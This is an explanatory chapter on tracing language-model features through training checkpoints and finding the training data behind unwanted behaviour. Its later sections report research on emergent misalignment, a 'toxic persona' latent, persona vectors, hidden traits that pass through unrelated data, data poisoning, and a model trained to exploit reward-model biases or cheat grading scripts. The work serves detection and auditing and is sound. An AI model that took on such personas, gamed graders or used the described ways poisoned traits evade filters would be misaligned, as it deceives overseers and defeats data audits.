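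## Following features through training checkpoints

Checkpoints can show when a feature formed in the original model, whereas a retraining experiment shows only whether the feature depends on certain documents. If the developers also published the order of the training data, researchers can work out which documents the model had been trained on by that point.

Researchers can use checkpoints to rule out documents. If a feature had fully formed by step 20,000, a document that first reached the model at step 90,000 can't have helped form it, although it may have changed the feature later. Checkpoints also narrow the search. The open Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. If a feature developed mostly between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the text the model read in that interval was 0.7% of the total, which is still about 2 billion tokens.

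### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Researchers could train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, but the latents would be hard to match, as they are even for a single model. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. Let $x^{(s)}$ be the activation vector that the checkpoint from step $s$ computes at a given token. Then

$$f_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_s w_j^{(s)} \cdot x^{(s)} + c_j\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(s)} = b^{(s)} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{(s)}$$

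where $\sigma$ is ReLU or a similar function. Each latent has a single activation $f_j$, computed from all the checkpoints together, but a separate direction $d_j^{(s)}$ for each one. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_s \lVert x^{(s)} - \hat{x}^{(s)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_s \sum_j \Omega\big(f_j\, \lVert d_j^{(s)} \rVert\big)$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty that grows with the latent's contribution.

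The directions can vary in length here, and the length $\lVert d_j^{(s)} \rVert$ measures the feature's strength at step $s$. If the model doesn't yet have the feature at a checkpoint, a long direction would increase both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. Suppose the eye-symptom latent has an activation of 2.0 at "floaters" and lengths of 0.01 at step 512, 0.4 at step 2,000 and 1.0 at step 20,000. Its contributions to the three reconstructions then have lengths of 0.02, 0.8 and 2.0. The activation is the same for all three, so it doesn't show this growth on its own.

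Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked this measure in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* by training simple classifiers to predict from one checkpoint's activation vectors whether a latent was active. The classifier's error tended to be smaller when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

### When features appear

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, most of them from before step 10,000. Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to grow around step 1,000 and peaked at very different times. Once formed, most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. The same turning point appeared in two Pythia models trained with different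 seeds, in a version of GPT-2, and when the researchers used half as many checkpoints.

Simpler features tended to form earlier. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token formed at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while those that detect repeated sequences or a specific context mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But the tendency is weak. In a sample of 100 features from Pythia-160M, the correlation between a feature's complexity and the time of its peak was only 0.31.

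A feature can exist before the model makes much use of it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured each feature's effect on a task, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Let $E_j^{(s)}$ be the change in the model's preference for the right word when latent $j$ is off, which they estimated from gradients. The share of the effect that belongs to step $s$ is

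$$R_j^{(s)} = \frac{|E_j^{(s)}|}{\sum_{s'} |E_j^{(s')}|}$$

Effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three checkpoints give shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Effects a hundred times smaller would give the same shares, so they restricted the analysis to the features with the largest effects.

One study compared three checkpoints of Pythia-1B, taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. Many early features responded to fragments of words, such as "-ans", while later ones responded to classes of words, such as prepositions or plural nouns for people. New features kept forming after the model's accuracy had levelled off. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features that responded to multiple languages replaced several that had responded to only one.

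One Pythia latent, for "man", had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at the first, middle and last checkpoints, so it hardly mattered at the middle one. Someone comparing only the first and last would have thought the feature was steady.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, then matched latents across checkpoints by how well their activations correlated. They followed about 50 long-lived features in each model. By step 1,000, these features responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were still nearly unrelated to the final ones. About a third were weakly active before any training, so no document can have created that initial response.

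These results may not apply to an eye-symptom feature. Stecher and colleagues ignored latents active on less than 0.5% of tokens. That cutoff would exclude three of the six eye-related latents in the earlier table, including the one for retinal detachment. In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 long-lived features with unclear labels, many of which responded to garbled characters, raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32 had almost no effect.

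### Word statistics first

The model's loss falls fastest before most of these features start to grow. Ge and colleagues found that in this period the model mainly learns how often each token occurs and which token tends to follow which. Its loss approached the lowest value possible with those statistics alone. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the later one the feature learning phase. A model in the first phase might predict "detachment" after "retinal" without connecting either word to floaters earlier in the paragraph.

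*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes a similar start to training in a range of models. When the influence of single-word frequency peaked, simple statistics accounted for 86 to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. The influence of single-word frequency then declined, and the influence of five-word sequences grew.

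The two phases probably overlap. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia-6.9B at step 512, well before step 1,000. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the last layer's activation vectors whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model chose between the two verb forms at chance. The token vectors that the model uses to compute logits did not yet reflect the distinction.

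The date of a feature therefore depends on the measurement. Testing what the model writes about floaters could give a later date than applying a classifier to its activations. The geometry of the activations can change even earlier. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that in 11 of 12 tasks in Pythia-410M, these changes preceded the steepest rise in a classifier's ability to detect a concept.

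### How often a fact must appear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared the model's representations with counts from its training data. They studied factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument, rather than dictionary features. If $s$ is the model's vector for the subject, "Miles Davis", and $o$ is the vector from which it predicts the answer, "trumpet", a relation has a linear representation when one formula works for nearly all its pairs:

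$$o \approx W s + b$$

The researchers estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples. They then used the formula to edit a subject's vector to make the model give another answer from the same relation, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis, and counted how often this worked. They treated a relation with a success rate above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

For two OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Above a certain average count, relations consistently had a linear representation, however early the checkpoint:

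| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

The success rate correlated at 0.82 with co-occurrence, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. The OLMo results suggest that larger models need fewer examples. But GPT-J needed twice as many as OLMo-7B despite being nearly as large, perhaps because it trained on different text or because the researchers had to count its co-occurrences by document. Merullo and colleagues say that three models are too few to establish the effect of model size.

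A model can also recall facts without such a representation. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included examples, but the linear edit worked for just 44%. Each star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average.

We can't use these thresholds to determine whether 800 documents that mention both floaters and vision loss are enough to produce a shared feature. The thresholds are averages over all the pairs in a relation, and a formula that maps one concept to another is different from a feature that covers both.

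Merullo and colleagues also reversed the inference, using the quality of linear representations to estimate how often a term appeared in the training data. A predictor fitted to OLMo-7B came within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of answers in GPT-J, compared with 42% for one that used only the model's probabilities and accuracy. Some errors were large, as with "Princess Diana", which appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's data but was estimated at 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The method did only slightly better than guessing the average for co-occurrences, which matter more for the eye feature.

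Frequent terms differ from rare ones in many ways, so these correlations don't prove that frequency is the cause. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is by changing the frequencies. They trained models with 163 million parameters to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models chose the country they had seen more often. This tendency was much weaker when all countries appeared about equally often in the training text.

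Chan and colleagues also varied the share of worked comparisons in the training data. At 0.01%, the models never learned to compare countries correctly. At 0.1%, they began to do so around step 2,500, and at 1%, within the first 1,000 steps. These results are based on the models' answers, not on their features.

Frequency isn't the only influence on which facts a model learns and retains. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia and recorded which people, places and things the text mentioned at each training step, including indirect mentions such as "the team". Their largest model learned 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times between checkpoints and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

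### Why timing is weak evidence of cause

Suppose the eye-symptom feature starts to grow at step 1,000. Developers usually shuffle their data, so eye-related documents arrive throughout training, and finding some shortly before that step would not be enough to explain the growth. If documents average 1,000 tokens, each Pythia step covers about 2,000 of them. With the proportions of the invented collection, every step would include about four documents on floaters and ten on vision loss, and 1.6 documents per step would mention both. By step 1,000, the model would have trained on about 1,600 documents that mention both.

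As training proceeds, the number of documents a model has been trained on grows steadily for almost any subject, recipes included. A feature that strengthens during training will therefore correlate with that running total, even when the subject is unrelated to the feature.

Many features also start to grow at about the same time, which suggests a common cause in the training process. He and colleagues trained three small models on the same text in the same order, changing only how fast the token vectors learned. The median feature of those vectors peaked at step 128 in the slowest setting, step 64 in the middle one and step 32 in the fastest, a difference that the documents can't explain.

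A feature may also depend on others that have to form first. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, so a document with repeated text could have little effect on an induction head before those form and a large effect afterward. Similarly, a leaflet that mentions "floaters" might have little effect on an eye-symptom feature until the model can distinguish the symptom from the floaters used in a swimming pool.

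The crosscoder can itself cause errors by combining two features into one. Ge and colleagues found that most features' directions before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their later directions, even though each feature kept the same latent number. Suppose a model first has a feature for the word "retina" and later replaces it with one for eye symptoms. Both would be active on many of the same passages, so a crosscoder might assign them to one latent, and that latent's strength over training would look like the history of a single feature.

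The opposite error is to conclude from a graph of one latent that the model gained a concept and then lost it. In Ge and colleagues' largest dictionary, three latents responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a different part of training, so a graph of any one of them could lead to this error. Smaller dictionaries divided the concept among fewer latents.

The sparsity penalty can also make a weak feature look absent. Take a latent with an activation of 1, a penalty equal to its contribution, and $\lambda = 1$. If the feature's true strength at a checkpoint is $a$, training chooses the length $n$ that minimises

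$$(a - n)^2 + n$$

which is $a - 0.5$, or zero if that is negative. A feature with a true strength of 0.4 early in training and 2.0 at the end would have lengths of 0 and 1.5, so it would seem to appear later than it did. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found this problem, called complete shrinkage, in crosscoders that compare a base model with its chat version. Ge and colleagues' penalty levels off for large contributions, which should reduce the shrinkage of strong features but may not save weak ones.

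The choice of checkpoints also affects how features appear to develop. In He and colleagues' dictionary for the token vectors of Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did.

### What checkpoints could show about the eye feature

A finished model can't show whether floaters and vision loss started out separate and merged, or started out together in a broader group that later split. Checkpoints can. Researchers could take a model such as Pythia-6.9B, find directions for floaters, vision loss and earache at each checkpoint by subtracting average activation vectors, and compare them. This doesn't require a crosscoder, so it avoids the errors above. The results might look like these invented ones:

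| Step | Joint documents read | Similarity of floaters and vision loss | Similarity of floaters and earache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 800 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 3,200 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 20,000 | 32,000 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 143,000 | 229,000 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Here the model first groups all three complaints, then separates earache from the other two. If floaters and vision loss had merged instead, their similarity would have risen from near zero to 0.70. The researchers should use sentences that share few words, since two sentences that both contain "eye" can have similar vectors even in an untrained network.

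The split fits the theory that models learn the strongest patterns in word statistics first. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives this order for a simplified model with small starting weights, in which the time a pattern takes to appear is inversely proportional to its strength. In the earlier two-word example, the shared pattern was nine times as strong as the distinction, so if the shared pattern appeared at step 500, the distinction would appear at around step 4,500.

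To test whether the joint documents affect this history, researchers could change when a model trains on them. One model would train on them throughout, and another only after step 20,000, with unrelated text moved forward to fill the gap. If the two symptoms became similar at the usual time in both models, other text must have been enough to make them similar. If their similarity in the second model stayed low until the joint documents were introduced and then rose, those documents would be the likely cause.

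## Using features to find the data behind unwanted behaviour

When a model shows unwanted behaviour, its developers want to know which training data to remove or fix. They can look for features that became more active when the behaviour appeared and read the text that activates those features. They can then change the suspected data and retrain the model, though few studies do this.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

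Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it misbehave more broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called the effect emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the features behind it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

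Researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. For example, a wrong health answer might be that someone with sudden floaters in their vision doesn't need to see a doctor. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any one subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

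The researchers had a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ran it on the model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 questions that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and calculated how much each latent's average activation had risen:

$$\Delta_j = \bar f_j^{\text{after}} - \bar f_j^{\text{before}}$$

A latent can rise without causing anything, so they tested the 1,000 largest increases by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation vector at every token:

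$$x \rightarrow x + \alpha\, d_j$$

They kept $\alpha$ small enough that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent. Ten latents had directions that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models behave better when subtracted. The strongest was latent 10, which the researchers named the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Its rise in activation also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

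Wang and colleagues ran another test that helps explain why training on bad advice would activate this latent. They added the toxic persona direction to the original model and measured its loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on all the datasets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the correct ones. Activating the latent makes bad advice easier to predict, so gradient descent pushes the model towards activating it, and the latent then affects answers on other subjects too.

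Retraining also reversed the effect. One model had become misaligned after training on insecure code. When the researchers fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. After a similarly short run on correct health advice, the figure was 0.5%. The toxic persona latent became less active in both cases, though with health advice it didn't return to its original level.

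These experiments give good evidence that the fine-tuning data changed how active the latent was. But the researchers found the latent with a dictionary trained on the base model's activations, so it must have originated before fine-tuning, most likely in pretraining.

### What the activating text suggests about origin

To find out what the latent represents, Wang and colleagues searched WebText and LMSYS-Chat-1M for the passages that activate it most. The WebText passages are mostly toxic speech by morally questionable people. In one, two airmen from the Second World War joke about firing at mansions. Another is a mock history of Texas that makes light of slavery, and a third is a news report about an award that ridicules sexist remarks. In the chat data, the latent is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. It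 is especially active on jailbreaks in which the user tells the model to play an unscrupulous character.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model may have learned a range of personas during pretraining, including misaligned ones, and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies one of these. The passages fit this account and suggest that quotations from unpleasant people helped to form the latent. They don't prove this, because the researchers didn't train the dictionary on WebText, and nobody trained a GPT-4o without such quotations to see whether the latent would still form.

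In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for persona features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Steering with about 20% of their candidate features caused misalignment. How much a feature's activation rose didn't predict how strongly steering with it would misalign the model, so they had to test the candidates by steering. One feature in Gemma 3 27B activates on attempts to switch an assistant into an "evil" mode. Steering with it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

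The companies behind these models don't publish their training data, so Vetter and colleagues searched one million web pages from Ai2's public pretraining collection. They ranked the pages by mean activation for 23 features that caused misalignment. The top 1,000 pages for the "evil" feature were largely about villains. Other features turned up first-person accounts of abuse or stories about vigilantes. The pages for features related to sarcasm shared a mocking tone but no subject, and for some features no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top pages. A keyword search would have had trouble finding pages like these.

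The researchers then tested whether the pages could cause misalignment. They fine-tuned each model on the raw top 1,000 pages for one of its features, and that feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. For three features, they also turned the pages into chats. One language model wrote a question to go with each page, and another removed web clutter while keeping the original wording and tone as far as possible. Fine-tuning on these chats made at most 4.6% of answers misaligned, and in that run 32% of answers were incoherent.

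When GPT-4o mini instead wrote entirely new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, misalignment in Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4%, with just under 10% of answers incoherent. New chats inspired by random pages gave 4.0% under the same settings. Across models and settings, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected pages as with random ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). So the content of the pages mattered, but it had little effect until a language model had rewritten it as chats. Chats based on the pages for Gemma 3's feature also affected another model, making 10.8% of Gemma 2 9B's answers misaligned.

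Wang and colleagues had similarly found that malicious data written by people had a small and inconsistent effect on GPT-4o and barely activated the toxic persona latent.

The human-written pages may still have helped to form the features during pretraining. Fine-tuning only tests what a page does to a finished model, which already has the features. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, and a chat in which the assistant behaves badly would do this better than a fan page about a villain. Testing whether such pages helped to form the persona would require adding them to the pretraining data or filtering them out, which was beyond the team's budget. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational.

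### Scoring fine-tuning data before using it

Even if the origin of a persona feature is uncertain, developers can use the feature to look for bad data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. The model became measurably misaligned when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona latent was already more active at 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero, so a developer who monitored only the model's answers would have missed the problem.

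Unlike the previous method, the loss test doesn't require a training run. If adding the toxic persona direction lowers the original model's loss on an example, the example is suspect. Wang and colleagues measured how well this test separated incorrect advice from correct advice. It scored 0.82 on individual examples and 0.91 on averages over 6,000 examples, where 1 is a perfect classifier.

Persona vectors offer another way to screen data, with no dictionary at all. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025. To get a vector for a trait such as "evil", they had a model answer the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, then subtracted one set's average activation vector from the other's. Let $v$ be the resulting vector, and let $a(x, y)$ be the model's average activation vector over answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The score of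 a dataset with $n$ examples is

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, \hat y_i)\big)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $y_i$ is the answer in the training data and $\hat y_i$ is the answer the model would have given before training. This is the Projection Difference that Kowal and colleagues later derived as a cheap approximation to Concept Influence.

Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer matters because some prompts call for evil-sounding answers. If a prompt requests a villain's speech, the training answer might project 3.0 onto the "evil" vector and the model's own answer 2.9. With a difference of only 0.1, the example would teach the model almost nothing new. If a user asks about sudden floaters in their vision, a training answer that callously tells them to stop complaining might project 1.2 and the model's own answer −0.3, a difference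 of 1.5. The persona-vector score therefore ranks the bad advice above the villain's speech, reversing the order that a search for the strongest activations would give.

Chen and Arditi's team tested the scores for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of their datasets openly displayed one of these traits, and others contained mistakes in subjects such as medicine, code and mathematics. The scores, calculated before fine-tuning, correlated strongly with how much of each trait the model showed afterwards. The trait also correlated, at 0.76 to 0.97, with how far the model's activations had moved along the vector during fine-tuning.

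They also scored real conversations, including some from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples produced more of the trait than fine-tuning on random ones, even after a language-model judge had removed the examples that visibly displayed it. In this setting, activations contained information that a reader of the text would miss. The drawbacks are that the model has to write its own answer to every prompt and the developer has to name the trait in advance.

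### Comparing datasets without naming the fault

A developer who doesn't know what is wrong can compare a suspect dataset with an ordinary one. Jiang, Sun and colleagues described how to do this with a dictionary in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2025). They ran every document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded the maximum activation of each of 65,536 latents. For each latent, they took the share of documents in one dataset where it was active and subtracted the share in the other. If a latent for dismissing symptoms were active in 12% of a new set of health chats and 2% of an old set, it would score 10 percentage points and rank near the top.

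The model that reads the text doesn't have to be the model under investigation. This is convenient because one set of activations can be reused for any number of comparisons, but it also means that the latents describe the text and don't show what another model would learn from it.

On datasets with known differences, such as films of different genres, the top latents mostly matched those differences. A judge that gave 1 for the same concept and 0.5 for a related one scored them 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. Jiang and colleagues also compared the answers of different chatbots and found, for instance, that xAI's Grok-4 points out ambiguities in a question more often than nine other leading models.

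They compared this with two methods in which a language model reads pairs of documents and proposes differences. The dictionary found differences that were larger on average, and it used fewer tokens:

| Comparison | Dictionary | Model reads, then summarises | Model reads, then clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several chatbots | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
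| With and without a prompt about testing or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The language models tended to propose broad differences, such as "flawed reasoning", while the dictionary found narrower ones, such as asking clarifying questions. Narrower descriptions are more useful for finding the documents behind the unwanted behaviour.

Unwanted behaviour can also come from two things that are individually harmless but appear together too often. Jiang and colleagues searched for such pairs with normalised pointwise mutual information:

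$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

The score is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that only ever appear together. In the invented collection of a million documents, floaters and vision loss appear together 80 times more often than chance, and $P(i,j)$ is 0.0008, so the score is $4.38 / 7.13 = 0.61$. That would just pass the threshold of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used on internet comments. But they also discarded pairs whose labels had similar meanings, such as dogs and pets, because those associations are already obvious. They might well have discarded this pair too, since both labels describe eye symptoms.

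As a trial, researchers hid ten artificial texts with an odd pairing, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The feature dictionary found the pairing. A language model given the whole collection found such pairings only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

They then applied the method to the public fine-tuning data of Tulu 3, a model family from Ai2, and found that maths prompts in a particular format were associated with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model also produced the phrase when given prompts in that format. Such a specific match is unlikely to be an accident, so it is fairly strong evidence that the model learned the behaviour from this data, even without retraining the model.

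The dictionary may lack some of the features a safety auditor most needs. Only 61,521 of its latents had descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues think this may be because Goodfire, which made the dictionary, had removed many features for harmful content.

### Reading activations in words

A label from a dictionary is a short phrase that someone fixed in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with free text. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, takes an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to a few hundred tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes this error small on average:

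$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The finished systems accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Nothing in the error requires the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries, and they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point.

The method helped Anthropic find a fault in its own training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word was apparently not the trigger, because the descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five,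 the right language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote a word of it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared.

The model seemed to keep inferring, from very little evidence, that the user was really a speaker of another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that it had learned this from foreign-language examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found training data that fitted this description.

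This is better evidence than most searches produce, because the researchers predicted a specific and unusual fault before they found it. It would be stronger if a model trained without the faulty examples had stopped switching languages. A simple program could also have found the examples by checking whether each prompt and answer were in the same language, but it was the descriptions that gave the developers the idea to check.

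Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained on planted documents about reward-model biases. An auditing agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew of these biases and was exploiting them. With the descriptions and the ability to talk to the model, the agent could succeed without seeing any training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text didn't reliably help. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. (The verbaliser had an advantage here, since it began as a copy of the audited model and so had its knowledge of the planted documents.)

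When the agent could search only the pretraining data, plain text queries such as "reward model" led it to the planted documents almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing. When it could also search the fine-tuning data, it did worse with text search because it wrongly assumed the problem had started there and ran most of its searches on that data. The descriptions helped in that case.

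The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. A description that quotes a document is therefore poor evidence that the document was in the training data.

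### Traits that pass through unrelated text

All these methods work worst when nothing in the training text displays the trait. Anthropic describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The same thing happened with preferences for other animals and trees, with misalignment, and when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. Developers routinely train students on a teacher's output, a practice called distillation. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that unwanted traits can persist in the student even after researchers have removed them from the data.

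An owl feature is unlikely to activate on a list of numbers, so a search for documents that activate it would probably return other documents or none. Training on the list can still change how the student model responds to owls, because a gradient step on one text can also change the model's responses to others. The teacher model's preference for owls might slightly alter which words or numbers it generates, and training on that output could move the student's weights towards the teacher's.

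Suppose a pro-British teacher model uses "lovely" in 3% of its answers about cooking, and an ordinary model uses it in 2%. In 4,000 answers from each, the word would appear in 120 of the teacher's and 80 of the ordinary model's. A judge reading the answers one by one would find nothing odd. Comparing the two full sets might reveal the difference, but an auditor would still have to guess that "lovely" is related to Britain.

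Another possible explanation is that the trait comes from outside the fine-tuning data. The Alignment Forum post *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* suggests that a model may learn during pretraining what the Gemini assistant is like. Fine-tuning examples that merely identify the model as Gemini could then bring out all of that persona's traits, including ones that no fine-tuning example shows. If so, filtering the fine-tuning data for the trait wouldn't help, and searching that data wouldn't reveal the trait's source.

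In *GhostBusters*, a post from November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to find the responsible data in such a case. They write that language-model judges can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that the task is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. Their test used Phantom Transfer, a collection in which teacher models with a hidden liking for something answer ordinary instructions, along with answers from a clean teacher.

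The following details come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model, so they deserve some caution. The hidden preferences were for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Gemma 3 12B served as both teacher and student, and each of 4,000 poisoned answers had a clean counterpart. Neither filtering out open references nor paraphrasing every answer had stopped the preferences from transferring.

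The first task was to identify the favourite without being told what it was. Rosser and colleagues compared two methods that return labelled latents. ActDiff compares activations, and GradDiff compares gradients, which reflect what training on the text would change. GradDiff's labels concerned US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling, so they were related to the favourite in all four cases. ActDiff's labels were less clearly related. Four cases is a small sample, and "US politics" is much broader than Reagan, but the result fits the idea that a trait can affect training without showing up in the activations the text produces.

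The second task was to find the answers that led the student to mention the favourite, once the favourite was known. The researchers replaced 1% of the poisoned answers with their clean versions, retrained the student and measured how often it mentioned the favourite. When trained on all the poisoned answers, it did so 63% of the time. They also ran the test in reverse, starting from clean data and replacing half the answers with poisoned versions. MAGIC is an influence method that differentiates through the training run, and SwapMagic is the researchers' own method for choosing which answers to swap.

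| How the answers were chosen | Mentions after removing 1% of the poison | Mentions after adding 50% poison |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language-model judge | 54% | 5% |
| At random | 61% | 0% |

The judge did somewhat better than chance but far worse than the methods that estimate the effect of training. If the dataset had 4,000 answers, SwapMagic halved the mention rate by replacing about 40 of them, so the signal, though hard to see, was evidently spread unevenly across the answers.

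Training on the full set of poisoned answers produced a mention rate of 63%, but training on a random half of them produced no mentions. An answer's influence evidently depends on what else is in the training set.

In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, each with a prompt that said the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under that prompt, roughly the same as before training. When they mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16%.

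They argue that, with the poisoned data alone, the model could have associated the misbehaviour with either the task or the prompt, and training favoured the task. The clean examples had the same kind of task without the misbehaviour, so the model learned to associate the misbehaviour with the prompt instead. An auditor who tested each set separately would have found the poisoned examples nearly harmless and nothing wrong with the clean ones.

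GhostBusters avoids some of this difficulty because every poisoned answer has a clean version. A developer with a suspicious dataset has no clean versions and would have to generate them with a model known to be free of the trait. Rosser and colleagues call the task unrealistically favourable, according to Barlark, and warn that their methods took a long time to run and may be hard to apply to the largest models. They also found that replacing random answers with clean ones helped a little, so part of the benefit came from adding clean data rather than from finding the right documents.
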